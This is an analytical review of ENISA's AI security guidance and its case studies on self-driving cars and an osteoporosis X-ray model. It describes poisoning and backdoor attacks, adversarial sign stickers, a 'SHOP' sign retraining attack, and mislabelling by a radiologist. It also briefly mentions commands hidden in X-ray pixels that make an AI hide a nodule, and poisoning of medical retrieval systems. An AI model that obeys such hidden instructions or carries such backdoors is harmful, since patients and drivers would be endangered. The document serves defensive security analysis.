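Polemi and Praça's account of threats and controls largely summarises ENISA's 2021 report, to which they refer readers for more detail. The summary leaves out much of what an organisation would need to act.

| | ENISA, 2021 | Layer II, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threats | Six, including oracle attacks | Five, without oracle attacks |
| Controls | 37: 11 organisational, 10 technical and 16 specific to machine learning | About 15 in the text |
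| Timing | Life-cycle steps for each control | No steps |
| Weaknesses | A table that links each one to a control | A short list without links |
| Techniques | Examples for most controls | A few |
| Limits | Warnings beside many controls | Almost none |
| Bias | Outside the topic, apart from one control | A threat in its own right |
| Security testing | A few controls | A separate discussion |

The controls that Polemi and Praça leave out include a check for poisoning after the insurer has trained the model. ENISA's example of such a check was STRIP, a technique that disturbs an input and observes whether the prediction changes. A backdoored model may keep giving the same answer as long as the trigger is present, and this unusual stability reveals the backdoor. ENISA added that STRIP can take a lot of computing time. Polemi and Praça also leave out monitoring the model for sudden changes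 in behaviour and training staff to recognise attacks.

The framework also includes material on AI law, standards, ethics and research networks, and a list of tools. Two practical tools on the list are MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and case studies, and Counterfit, a Microsoft tool that automates security tests of AI systems. The framework warns that "no-code" software, which lets any employee build a model, could leave an organisation with models that nobody has audited.

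The 2021 report meets the four tests for this kind of guidance better than Layer II does. It lists specific controls and the life-cycle stages at which they apply, but doesn't say which to adopt first or who is responsible. Layer II names fewer controls and is no better on priorities or responsibility. It adds little to the 2021 report on defending a model, and a security officer who has read only Layer II should read that report next.

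### Why testing is hard

Polemi and Praça are more useful on checking whether a control works. They draw on a 2022 draft by ETSI, a European standards body, which explains why methods for testing ordinary software are hard to apply to AI.

One difficulty in testing is the oracle problem, which is unrelated to oracle attacks. An oracle here is the tester's source of correct answers. If a program adds sales tax, the tester can calculate the correct total and compare. But the insurer often doesn't know whether a new claim is fraudulent, so it can't tell whether a low score is right. It can check some relations between answers, such as whether the score stays the same when only the customer's name changes, but a model can pass these checks and still be wrong.

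Backdoors make the problem worse because a model with a backdoor will do well on the insurer's ordinary test claims. Researchers who plant a backdoor can test for it by adding the trigger to clean samples, but the insurer doesn't know the trigger phrase. Guessing a similar phrase may not be enough, since Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly didn't respond to triggers that resembled the real one.

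Another difficulty is non-determinism, which here means that a system can change as it continues to learn. If the insurer retrains its model every month, a test from March is weak evidence about the model in June. Even two models trained on the same data can differ. In *SilentCall*, when the number of poisoned examples was near the threshold, whether a model learned the backdoor depended on chance differences between training runs.

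Finally, the data determines how the model behaves. A programmer can read the insurer's code line by line and find nothing wrong, because the rule that lets certain claims through came from the labels. The insurer therefore has to test the data as well as the code, and then the model together with the systems around it.

ETSI's draft also covers criteria for deciding when to stop testing. Polemi and Praça mention these criteria but don't say what they are, so the insurer who learns from them why testing is hard still can't tell how much testing is enough.

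### How often practitioners see these attacks

An organisation needs to know how common these attacks are to decide how much to spend on the controls. Polemi and Praça cite a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, and report that 2.1% recognised evasion attacks and 1.4% poisoning attacks. Those percentages are three people and two people, so they are weak evidence of how common the attacks are.

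One of the three evasion cases involved job applicants who tried to game a hiring system. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One poisoning report was vague, but the other described how a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

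In all, 24 respondents said their AI systems had been circumvented. Besides the five cases above, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Polemi and Praça write that most of the attacks concerned the ICT infrastructure, which is true only if the nine unclear answers are excluded.

The sample was also not random, since Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Of the participants, 35 were academics without industry experience. Even in a random sample, three cases out of 139 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 6%. The survey would also miss attacks that nobody noticed, and only 29% of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning.

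The survey is more informative about why people do or don't worry. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often reasoned that no outsider could reach the training data. The sabotage case is a good counterexample to that reasoning, because the people responsible had authorized access. Respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning had put more safeguards in place, although the survey cannot establish that the knowledge was the cause.

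Other studies don't provide a better rate. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks and respond. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a question on whether respondents have met "a security issue related to Machine learning", but someone could answer yes because of an attack, a leak or a bug. On the evidence so far, the insurer has good reason to check its labelling contractor but no basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

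### Bias as a security threat

Polemi and Praça define a trustworthy AI system by eleven characteristics and count any event that compromises one of them as a threat. The last column of the table applies this rule to the insurer.

| Characteristic | Meaning | An event that would count as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | People answer for the system's results | Nobody knows who approved the model |
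| Accuracy | The output matches reality | The model misses a new type of fraud |
| Explainability | A person can understand a decision | Staff cannot explain a high score |
| Fairness | Bias and preference don't distort the result | Honest claims from one district score higher |
| Privacy | Personal data and models stay protected | A broker works out who has made a claim |
| Reliability | Results are consistent | The same claim gets two very different scores |
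| Resiliency | The system recovers from an attack | The insurer cannot restore a clean model |
| Robustness | Performance stays above an agreed minimum | Unusual claims after a storm confuse the model |
| Safety | The system doesn't cause unintended harm | A wrong score leaves a family without money for repairs |
| Security | The system resists attacks | The contractor plants bad labels |
| Transparency | People know about the AI and can challenge its results | Customers don't know that a model scored them |

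Most of these events can happen without an attacker. The argument for including them is that AI is socio-technical, a term Polemi and Praça take from NIST's AI risk management framework, meaning that people's behaviour and social conditions shape how the system works. If investigators spent years looking for fraud mainly in poor districts, the insurer's past claims will contain more proven fraud from those districts, and the model will learn to flag claims from people who live there more often. A firewall can't prevent this, and it harms customers whether or not anyone intended it.

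Attackers can also create bias on purpose. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines backdoors that make a language model biased, including cases where the model's own builder is the attacker and can poison as much of the data as they like. A team that treats bias only as a quality problem might not check whether someone introduced it deliberately.

The main objection is that this approach blurs the line between an attack and a fault. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found that practitioners often confuse machine-learning security with unrelated threats and defences. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that their respondents mixed up attacks and harmless failures. The distinction matters because an attacker reacts to a control. If the insurer blocks one kind of fraud, fraudsters look for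 another way in, but correcting a bias against one district provokes no such response.

Security teams have long planned for floods and human error, so bias shouldn't be left out just because the harm is unintended. The bigger problem is that Polemi and Praça want organisations to measure how social threats affect communities, democracies, society as a whole and people with different psychological profiles before estimating the risks, but don't provide a method. No insurer could measure all those effects for a fraud model. They also call for security experts, data scientists, social scientists, psychologists and lawyers to work together, but don't say who should decide when these experts disagree.

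ENISA's 2021 report takes a more practical approach by listing existing bias as a vulnerability that can lead to failure. This is a better fit because the bias is already present in the data or the model. The report also suggests checking that the training data is representative and that the model uses relevant attributes, and it names a few statistical criteria for fairness.

The insurer could therefore keep bias in its risk analysis but assign responsibility for it to the people who can fix it. The data science team would compare error rates between districts before each release, and the claims department would decide what difference is acceptable. The security team would step in if the difference changed suddenly without explanation, because someone might have tampered with the labels.

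## The third layer: sector guidance, with autonomous driving as the example

Layer III covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications in about four pages, with a short description and some documents to read for each. Polemi and Praça write that almost every sector already relies on AI, but they include only those for which they found security guidelines. They mention finance and shipping as users of AI but give no guidance for them.

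Early in the framework, Polemi and Praça also promise that Layer III will list high-risk AI systems, which they describe as "those that process personal data", but the list never appears. The description is misleading, because the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. For example, a shop's program for recommending shoes may process personal data without being high-risk.

### Fourteen documents, few of them about securing AI

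Polemi and Praça describe attacks on AI only in the part on cars. For energy, they list weaknesses such as remote maintenance, outdated control systems and data links between offshore and onshore sites. For health, they describe three ways to attack a connected medical device: through the device itself, its communication channel or its software. An attacker could use any of these against equipment that contains no AI. For telecommunications, they describe four uses of AI, including chatbots and fraud detection, but no threats to it.

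It draws those attacks from *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (hereafter the autonomous driving study), a 2021 study by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre. In it, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues examined how someone could attack the AI in self-driving cars. Judging by their titles and by Polemi and Praça's descriptions, most of the other documents cover either security or AI, but not both.

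| Sector | Document | Does it concern the security of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A 2017 expert report on cybersecurity in the energy sector | No, it covers the sector's security in general |
| Energy | A 2021 report on how AI is transforming the energy industry | No, it covers uses of AI |
| Energy | A 2021 publication by a US energy laboratory on AI for cybersecurity | No, it treats AI as a security tool |
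| Energy | ENISA's 2022 market analysis of connected devices in distribution grids | No, it covers the market for securing those devices |
| Health | A 2020 US standard that defines AI terms for health care | No, it covers vocabulary |
| Health | A 2023 white paper by a UN focus group on AI for health | Not mainly, it covers AI in health in general |
| Health | ENISA's 2016 report on smart hospitals | No, it covers connected hospitals |
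| Health | ENISA's 2022 report on pseudonymisation in health | Indirectly, since a model may use the protected data |
| Cars | The autonomous driving study | Yes |
| Cars | ENISA's 2019 good practices for smart cars | In part, it includes measures against manipulated inputs and data |
| Cars | The work of a UN focus group on AI for driving | No, it covers how to evaluate the AI's driving |
| Cars | A 2021 report by the same group on safety data | No, it covers the ethics and law of monitoring |
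| Telecoms | A 2019 UN specification for machine learning in 5G networks | No, it covers architecture and vocabulary |
| Telecoms | A 2020 report for the Dutch telecoms regulator on AI | In part, it covers the risks of AI and how to supervise them |

Only one of the fourteen clearly concerns the security of AI, and two more partly do. None of the three is about energy or health, and Polemi and Praça list neither the medical imaging study nor the electricity study. Monika Adamczyk edited both studies and the framework, so ENISA can hardly have overlooked them. Perhaps the framework's text was final before the studies were. A hospital that relied on Layer III would find a report from 2016 but not the study that examines a medical AI system.

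### How a self-driving car decides what to do

Dede and colleagues focus on cars that can drive without human help, either under certain conditions or everywhere. They describe the software as a three-stage pipeline of perception, planning and control. Suppose such a car has to turn left at a junction.

In the perception stage, the car's software uses data from cameras and lidar to find lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and to locate the car on a map. Cameras capture colour, which the software needs to read signs and traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, works better than cameras in rain and fog.

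Planning has three steps. Route planning treats the road network as a graph, with junctions as points and roads as the links between them, and looks for the route with the shortest total distance or time. Behavioural planning then selects a series of actions, such as stopping before a junction, watching the oncoming traffic and turning when the way is clear. Motion planning converts these actions into an exact path.

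In the control stage, the car follows that path by steering, accelerating and braking. A common method continuously compares the desired speed with the actual speed and calculates a correction:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here e is the difference between the two speeds. The first term depends on the current difference, the second on differences that have built up over time, and the third on how fast the difference is changing. Engineers choose the three constants to make the ride accurate and smooth.

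In 2021, machine learning mattered most in perception. Dede and colleagues considered learned motion planners too immature for commercial cars, and manufacturers had not yet put learned control models into their cars. But an error in perception also affects planning and control. If the software misses a pedestrian, the planner will choose a path as if the road were empty, and the controls will follow it.

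### Five ways to attack the car

The simplest of the five hypothetical attacks in the study needs no access to the car. Someone puts stickers on a stop sign, or projects light onto lane markings, so that cars misread them. The attacker first has to find a pattern that fools the image model. One basic method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

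The original image is x, and L measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how L changes with each pixel, and ε sets the size of the change to the image. This faint noise easily stops working when the light or viewing angle changes, so attackers apply random changes in light and angle while they compute the pattern.

Researchers have already fooled real cars. In one case they used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. In a small experiment, Dede and colleagues trained a sign detector on German road images. A sticker-like change to a "keep right" sign made the detector read it as "priority road". In a second test, faint changes to a whole image made the detector report more than 100 signs in a scene that had two. The second attack would require access to the car's computer. Dede and colleagues altered digital images,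 not real signs, and give no success rate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such attacks would work on the road.

The suggested countermeasures are a hardened model, several sensors, a comparison with a digital map, and radio messages to the car listing nearby signs. The map is a good defence for a permanent stop sign but may not include a temporary speed limit at roadworks. The damage is limited to the cars that pass the altered sign.

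In the next attack, the attacker uses an ordinary software flaw to break into the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, over the internet. The attacker then moves into the car's internal network and intercepts the data that the perception system sends to the planning system. Small changes to this data could make the car accelerate at a stop sign. A tampered part installed during maintenance could have the same effect. The attack is hard to detect, and the attacker could automate it across a fleet.

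Dede and colleagues recommend standard security practices, a hardened model and redundant hardware. The standard practices are probably the most valuable. If the components on the internal network authenticate one another, an attacker will find it hard to insert false data, even if the planner is easy to fool.

The third attack exploits the way a manufacturer improves its model. Cars send the company images of situations their model has trouble interpreting. The attacker puts up a sign that looks like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Passing cars stop and send images of it, and an employee trains the model not to stop for such signs. The attacker repeats this with different cars until an update includes this change. The attacker can then turn the T on any real stop sign into an H, and updated cars may drive through.

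This is a clever form of poisoning because the employee's label is correct. A "SHOP" sign is not a stop sign, so a second person who checked the label would agree with it. The study's countermeasures for this attack are a hardened model, redundant hardware and signs that authenticate themselves to the car. Redundant hardware would do little, since a second computer with the same model would make the same mistake. Dede and colleagues are more helpful on detection. They say that a robust process for validating reported anomalies could catch the attack, which becomes harder to find after the update.

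The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, and those in *SilentCall*, make this attack look more worrying. If their results on language models also hold for models that recognize road signs, a manufacturer can't assume that millions of ordinary images from its fleet will cancel the effect of a few hundred "SHOP" signs.

The fourth attack targets the manufacturer's servers. An outsider who breaks in, or a dishonest employee, sends every car an update that stops it from detecting pedestrians. The cars accept the update because it comes from a trusted server. Dede and colleagues list 16 countermeasures, all of them general IT security measures, including patches, intrusion detection, limited access rights and checks on software before installation.

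In the last attack, someone jams the car's wireless sensors and communications, or sends false satellite signals that overpower the weak real ones. The car then lacks data or miscalculates its position. The suggested defences include receivers that detect interference, checks for unusually strong signals, and satellites that authenticate their signals. Even if the AI works perfectly, it may make a dangerous decision because its data is false.

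### Where the layers overlap

The framework's three layers can be applied to the five attacks as follows.

| Attack | General security | AI-specific security | Sector-specific security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and lanes | None needed | Evasion of the image model | Road signs, markings and maps |
| Interception at the planning module | A flaw in the head unit and an internal network without authentication | Manipulated inputs to the planner | The design of the car's network |
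| Poisoned stop-sign data | Little | Poisoning of the training data | Reports from the fleet and the meaning of signs |
| Rogue firmware | A break-in at the server and a false update | None needed | Effects on a whole fleet in traffic |
| Jamming and false positioning | Incident response and logs | None needed | Sensors and satellite receivers |

No attack fits entirely into one column. The rogue firmware attack comes closest, because general controls can prevent it. But someone who knows cars still has to decide what a fleet should do when an update turns out to be malicious. The interception attack needs controls from all three layers.

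The layers are more useful for sorting controls than for sorting attacks. A manufacturer could give server security to its IT department, model testing to its machine learning team and sensors to its vehicle engineers, but each team could then assume that another would stop the interception attack. The IT department might leave the internal network to the engineers, who might trust the head unit because IT had approved its software. To avoid such gaps, someone has to be responsible for defending the whole path of the attack.

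Dede and colleagues similarly recommend an end-to-end approach that combines AI security with ordinary security. Polemi and Praça mostly lose this advantage in their summary. Layer III describes each attack, such as poisoning stop-sign detection, in a single line and omits the steps, the damage and the countermeasures.

### From the attacks to recommendations

The autonomous driving study ends with 33 recommendations under five headings. Under the first, the study recommends that companies keep testing models and data throughout their life, since an update can introduce new weaknesses. Companies should also keep records that let investigators reconstruct a decision after an accident.

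The second group concerns suppliers. A car can contain dozens of electronic control units from several manufacturers, and developers often use pre-trained models from the internet whose origin nobody guarantees. Dede and colleagues want one AI security policy to cover all these suppliers.

The end-to-end approach includes, for example, tamper-resistant sensors, authenticated components, and limits on how much a model can change after deployment. Those limits would make the "SHOP" attack harder. The guidance also recommends "homogeneous AI solutions" for the industry, which is more questionable. Shared components are easier to test and maintain, but if every manufacturer used the same sign detector, one sticker could fool all their cars.

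The remaining groups cover incidents and expertise. Dede and colleagues want companies to hold drills that include senior managers, follow mandatory standards for reporting AI incidents, and form teams of automotive, machine learning and security experts. They warn that people often take security seriously only after an incident.

Many of the recommendations are vague. Eight of the 33 begin with "promote", and others call for a security "culture". The descriptions of the attacks are more useful to someone securing a car. They list controls and the parties involved, such as manufacturers and mobile operators, but don't rank the controls or describe how to test most of them.

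### Binding rules for vehicles

Carmakers also have to follow binding security rules that Layer III doesn't mention. The current version of these rules is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The original text dates from 22 January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. Dede and colleagues discuss the regulation as a draft. The regulation was more than two years old when Polemi and Praça wrote the framework.

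Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs approval for the cybersecurity of each vehicle type. It must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for handling cyber risks. These processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of that type remains in use. For each type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, manage risks from suppliers, and test its security measures. An annex lists threats it must consider, with matching mitigations.

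The approval authority then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't tested its measures sufficiently. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. The regulation applied to all new vehicles in the EU from 7 July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the security vendor VicOne.

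The regulation therefore does well on two of the four tests for useful guidance, because it assigns responsibility and requires evidence that controls work. It is less specific about time, requiring manufacturers to deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe", while ENISA warned in 2026 that attackers may exploit a new flaw within hours or minutes. A carmaker also can't install untested patches as freely as a hospital can on its X-ray server, since a faulty update could make cars crash.

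The regulation clearly applies to hacked servers and internal networks, but less clearly to altered street signs. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign does not touch any component of the car.

Newer safety rules may help close this gap. On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor their performance on the road. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Most drivers would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it. If authorities include altered signs in their tests, manufacturers will have to deal with the problem even if it isn't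 classed as a cyberattack.

The reports differ on when these rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who expects January 2027. The second date is more credible because it comes from a named official.

The risk has also grown since the autonomous driving study. In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that the evidence on attacks came from theory and controlled experiments, and that this could change quickly as more automated cars reached the road. According to an International Energy Agency study reported by The Korea Herald, private fleets of driverless taxis in China and the US more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. The agency expects between 700,000 and three million by 2035.

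### What a usable sector layer would contain

Polemi and Praça conclude their discussion of Layer III by warning that "fragmented recommendations" on problems that all sectors share become obstacles. The same criticism applies to their own reading lists. They suggest that companies work together through information sharing and analysis centres, where organisations in a sector exchange information about threats. They also want each sector to publish its problems and solutions so that others can learn from them.

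This is sensible advice, because outsiders rarely know how a carmaker handles reports from its fleet. Beyond listing problems, a sector layer should describe a typical system, follow an attack through it from start to finish, and attach a control, a responsible person and a check to each step. It should also state which binding rules apply. A hypothetical entry for the "SHOP" attack could look like this.

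| Step in the attack | Control | Who is responsible | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars report many "SHOP" signs | Flag similar reports that arrive in a short period | The fleet data team | Add fake reports and see whether the system flags them |
| An employee labels the sign "do not stop" | Require a safety review for any label that tells cars to ignore a sign | The head of labelling | Review a sample of these labels each month |
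| The company retrains the model | Block the update if the new model misses damaged or altered stop signs | The head of perception | Run every version on a fixed set of such signs, including "SHOP" |
| The attacker alters a real stop sign | Stop if either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign | The vehicle safety engineers | Drive past an altered sign on a test track |

The company should start by testing the retrained model. This test catches the dangerous result even if the poisoned images came from an unexpected source, and it costs little to repeat. The safety review can come next. The map check can wait longer because it requires accurate maps and changes to the car's software.

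Sector knowledge also determines what a system should do when a control fails. The hospital can switch off its X-ray model for a night, but a driverless car on a motorway can't simply switch off its AI. Before the car goes on the road, its engineers have to design and test a safe way for it to slow down and leave the traffic.

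## The medical imaging study: an X-ray model for osteoporosis

The medical imaging study is more useful to a hospital securing an X-ray model than the health documents in Layer III. ENISA describes one hypothetical system in detail, lists 13 threats to it and proposes 29 controls. In the scenario, a radiology practice wants to diagnose osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, faster and more accurately. Radiologists diagnose it mainly from X-rays, and the number of X-rays has grown much faster than the number of radiologists. ENISA cites a Royal College of Radiologists report that 230,000 National Health Service patients in Britain waited more than a month for X-ray results in 2016.

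### How the model produces a score

The practice uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model that passes small filters over an image. Filters in the early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns such as the texture of a bone.

Training such a network from scratch takes a vast number of images and a lot of computing power. The practice therefore downloads a free network that a large technology company trained on other images, and retrains only the last layers on its own X-rays. The early layers can already detect edges and textures, so a fairly small collection of X-rays is enough.

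Near the end of the network, the practice adds the patient's age, sex and body mass index (BMI). The network then produces two numbers, *a* for "osteoporosis" and *b* for "normal", and a function called softmax turns them into a probability:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* is 1.4 and *b* is 0, the radiologist sees a score of about 80%.

Before training, radiologists label old X-rays as healthy or diseased. The practice randomly assigns 80% of them to training, 10% to validation (used to adjust the model's settings) and 10% to the final test. A later ENISA table contradicts this by reserving the most recent 10% of the data for the final test. Testing on recent images would better show whether the model still works with a new scanner or a change in patients.

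ENISA also wants healthy and diseased X-rays to be equally common in the data. This helps the model learn to recognise both, but it can distort its scores. If half of the training images show the disease but only 10% of actual patients have it, an uncorrected score of 80% means a real probability of about 31%. A radiologist who takes the 80% literally will trust the model too much. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match real frequencies, would solve the problem, but ENISA mentions it only as a check for bias.

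### One patient's data in three databases

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to the practice for an X-ray.

1. The scanner sends the image by cable to a computer, where the radiologist enters her name, age, sex and BMI.
2. The computer sends everything except her name to the model, which runs on a cloud provider's server.
3. The model returns a score, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis from the image, the score and their own expertise.
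4. The system stores her file, including her name, in one cloud database and a copy without her name in another.

She isn't in the training database, which holds images of earlier patients. But her data may help retrain the model later.

| Database | Contents | Purpose | How long the practice may keep the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Earlier patients' X-rays, labels, age, sex and BMI | Build the model | Two years |
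| Retraining | New patients' X-rays, age, sex, BMI, scores and diagnoses | Improve the model | Two years |
| Patient files | Names, X-rays, age, BMI and scores | Provide evidence in a lawsuit | Twenty years |

The periods are ENISA's examples, and national law may set others. The practice also needs a fourth database, which ENISA describes but doesn't include in its count. The practice replaces each name in the training records with a random number, and this database links the numbers to the names. Anyone who steals both it and the training database can identify the patients.

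Another weakness of the retraining database is that its labels come from diagnoses radiologists made after seeing the model's score. If the model misses a case and the radiologist agrees, the mistake becomes a label and the next version learns from it. Performance monitoring may not reveal the problem, since the practice checks the model against the same diagnoses. ENISA warns that radiologists may trust the model too much and gradually lose their skill, but none of the 29 controls deals with this directly. The practice could have radiologists record their own reading before they see the score.

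### The security levels

Each of ENISA's ratings for the system comes with a concrete requirement.

| Property | Level | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Low | The service returns within a few days |
| Integrity | Critical | No degradation at any time |
| Confidentiality | Critical | Only a very small number of people have access |
| Traceability | High | Every action has a date and an identifiable author |

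Traceability has a high rating because the practice may have to show in court who did what. The ratings also help the practice choose between controls, since it can accept hours of downtime but not a wrong score.

The traceability and integrity ratings are questionable. By ENISA's own definitions, records that must serve as evidence need the critical level of traceability, and the patient files exist for that purpose. The integrity rating also seems inconsistent with the rest of the scenario, in which the practice retrains the model only after its accuracy falls below a limit set by experts.

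### Thirteen threats

Five of the threats concern security: a break-in at one of the components, evasion, human error, disclosure and poisoning. Six concern how the practice handles personal data. It might process the data unfairly or without a legal basis, tell patients too little, use the data for another purpose, collect more than it needs, or keep the data too long. The other two concern quality, namely inaccurate data and a model that is biased or unsuitable for the task.

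ENISA rates most of the possible harms as high, including physical injury, lawsuits, damage to the practice's reputation, phishing, and the loss of a job or loan because someone learned of the illness. It rates a feeling of invaded privacy as moderate. The table linking threats to harms contains errors. It lists an unsuitable model, but not data disclosure, as a cause of phishing, although ENISA elsewhere describes phishing as a result of leaked files. A practice that ranked its threats from this table would underestimate the harm a leak does to patients.

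### Noise at the scanner

In ENISA's evasion scenario, an attacker breaks into the scanner or the X-ray software and adds noise to the images. The attacker first has to calculate which noise will fool the model. This is easier because most of the network is public and the attacker can download it. The retrained last layers are secret, so the attacker may still need some trial and error.

The model then gives the altered image a low score, even though the patient has osteoporosis. The noise is too faint for a person to see, and the signs of disease remain in the image, so a radiologist who examines it carefully can still find them. But a radiologist who relies on the score may send the patient home untreated.

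ENISA proposes adversarial training and a model design that is harder to fool. Both could help, but an attacker may not need to add noise to the X-ray. Someone who controls the computer in the X-ray room can change the score on the screen, and training the model won't prevent that. The practice should therefore first make sure that the scanner, computer and server authenticate one another and that outsiders can't get into them. ENISA recommends such authentication but doesn't list evasion among the threats it reduces.

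ENISA also lists the failure to detect abnormal inputs as a weakness that allows evasion, yet the matching control checks data only for poisoning. Researchers have since worked on detection specifically for radiology, for example in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

Good evidence shows that medical models are vulnerable to attack. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (2025) cites successful attacks on models for radiology and electrocardiograms, by attackers with and without knowledge of the model's inner workings. The attacks include the same basic gradient method that researchers use to make a sign detector misread a road sign. There is much less evidence of real attacks. In 2019, researchers showed that malware could alter DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, but Radiology Business reports no known attack of this type.

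### A radiologist who mislabels X-rays

In the poisoning scenario, a malicious radiologist mislabels X-rays. ENISA suggests that the radiologist might be prejudiced against a group of patients, paid by a competing practice, or afraid of losing their job to AI. The last motive is realistic, since the survey by Grosse and colleagues includes a case of data labellers sabotaging their work for that reason.

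Suppose 1,000 of the practice's 2,000 X-rays show osteoporosis, and the radiologist marks 100 of these as healthy, all from men over 70. After the random split, about 80 of the false labels are in the training set, 10 in the validation set and 10 in the test set. The model learns that older men rarely have the disease. The final test doesn't expose this, because the model's wrong answers match the wrong labels.

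Most of ENISA's controls against poisoning are a poor fit for this attack.

- The STRIP test looks for a hidden trigger in the input, but here there is no trigger.
- A check for unusual data will find nothing strange, because the X-rays are genuine.
- Encryption protects the data on their way to the cloud, but the radiologist has changed the labels before then.
- A larger training set dilutes the false labels only if someone else labels the new images.

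ENISA also wants the practice to choose trustworthy radiologists with a good record. This is sensible, although a radiologist with a good record could still have a motive to falsify labels. Earlier in the study, ENISA says that other practitioners should verify the labels. That is a better control, but it isn't among the 29. If a second radiologist relabelled a random 200 of the 2,000 X-rays without seeing the first set of labels, this would expose about ten of the false labels. Radiologists sometimes disagree honestly, but ten disagreements that all concern older men would be suspicious.

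The second radiologist would also miss some poisoning. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) describes attacks that change the texture of an image so slightly that clinicians don't notice. The label looks correct and the image passes standard checks, but the model learns to classify a malignant case as benign. ENISA covers only poisoning by false labels.

Attackers could also compromise the model through the pre-trained network that the practice downloads. ENISA says it will detail the security risks of reusing such a network, but it gives them only one row in a table of weaknesses, and no control refers to that row. At a minimum, the practice should download the network from a source it trusts, check that nobody changed the file in transit, and run the STRIP test on the finished model.

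In *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen describe experiments from 2015 in which poisoned health data lowered the accuracy of models by as much as 24%. They think a similar loss is likely in practice, but know of no successful attack of this kind on a real device.

AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from a European radiology congress in March 2026, quotes the radiologist Renato Cuocolo as warning, "You can't patch a poisoned model; you must retrain it". Retraining on the same labels would bring the fault back, so the practice should record who labelled each X-ray so that it can remove one person's labels and retrain the model without them.

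### A database left open by mistake

In ENISA's example of human error, a network administrator giving a colleague access to one of the cloud databases chooses the wrong setting and makes the database public. Anyone who finds the address can then copy the contents.

The damage from a theft depends on which database is stolen. The patient files contain names and scores, so a thief could send convincing phishing messages to people with osteoporosis, and an insurer or employer could reject them. Theft of the training database, which contains no names, would do less harm unless the list of names leaks too.

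ENISA links four controls to human error: security by design, documentation, access rights and authentication. Access rights can limit who changes the settings. Authentication would normally help too, but anyone can open a public database without a password. It would be more effective to set the cloud service to block any setting that makes a database public, and to check daily from outside the network whether a stranger can open one. The practice should also encrypt the files and keep the keys elsewhere, so that a thief can't read the copies.

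None of the four controls covers what happens once somebody notices the leak. The GDPR normally gives the practice 72 hours to report it to the data protection authority.

Radiologists can also cause leaks by copying patient data into text files because the official software is inconvenient. ENISA recommends training them, but the practice should also fix the software.

### Newer kinds of radiology AI

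The practice's model only turns an X-ray into a score. Newer systems also read and write text, which creates new ways to attack them. Cuocolo described attackers who put written commands in the pixels of a lung X-ray, where the radiologist doesn't see them, to make the AI hide a nodule. He also warned that an image-generating model might reproduce a recognisable scan of a real patient.

Some systems look up medical texts and images in a knowledge base before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can poison the knowledge base without changing the model or its training data. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents such an attack, which works without the attacker knowing what the doctor will ask. ENISA's controls for training data would have to cover the knowledge base as well, with checks for as long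 as anyone can add to it.

AuntMinnieEurope reports that Cuocolo considers the radiologist the final layer of security for all these systems. He wants radiologists to check the AI's findings against the original image and to deliberately attack their own systems, for example by trying to make a model find a fracture where there is none. A practice could run such a test in an afternoon without special equipment. However, radiologists are an effective safeguard only to the extent that they judge the image independently of the AI's score.

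### The 29 controls and their trade-offs

ENISA labels nine of its controls as cybersecurity, 13 as privacy and seven as both. Sorting them by what they do is more useful, and gives eight general security controls, 11 specific to AI and ten for data protection. This second grouping is not ENISA's, and some controls could go in another group. For example, ENISA labels logging as a privacy control, but any secure system needs logs. The tables give the trade-offs as ENISA states them.

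| General security (8) | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| Security by design | The practice may have to give up functions it can't secure |
| Documentation of the system | None |
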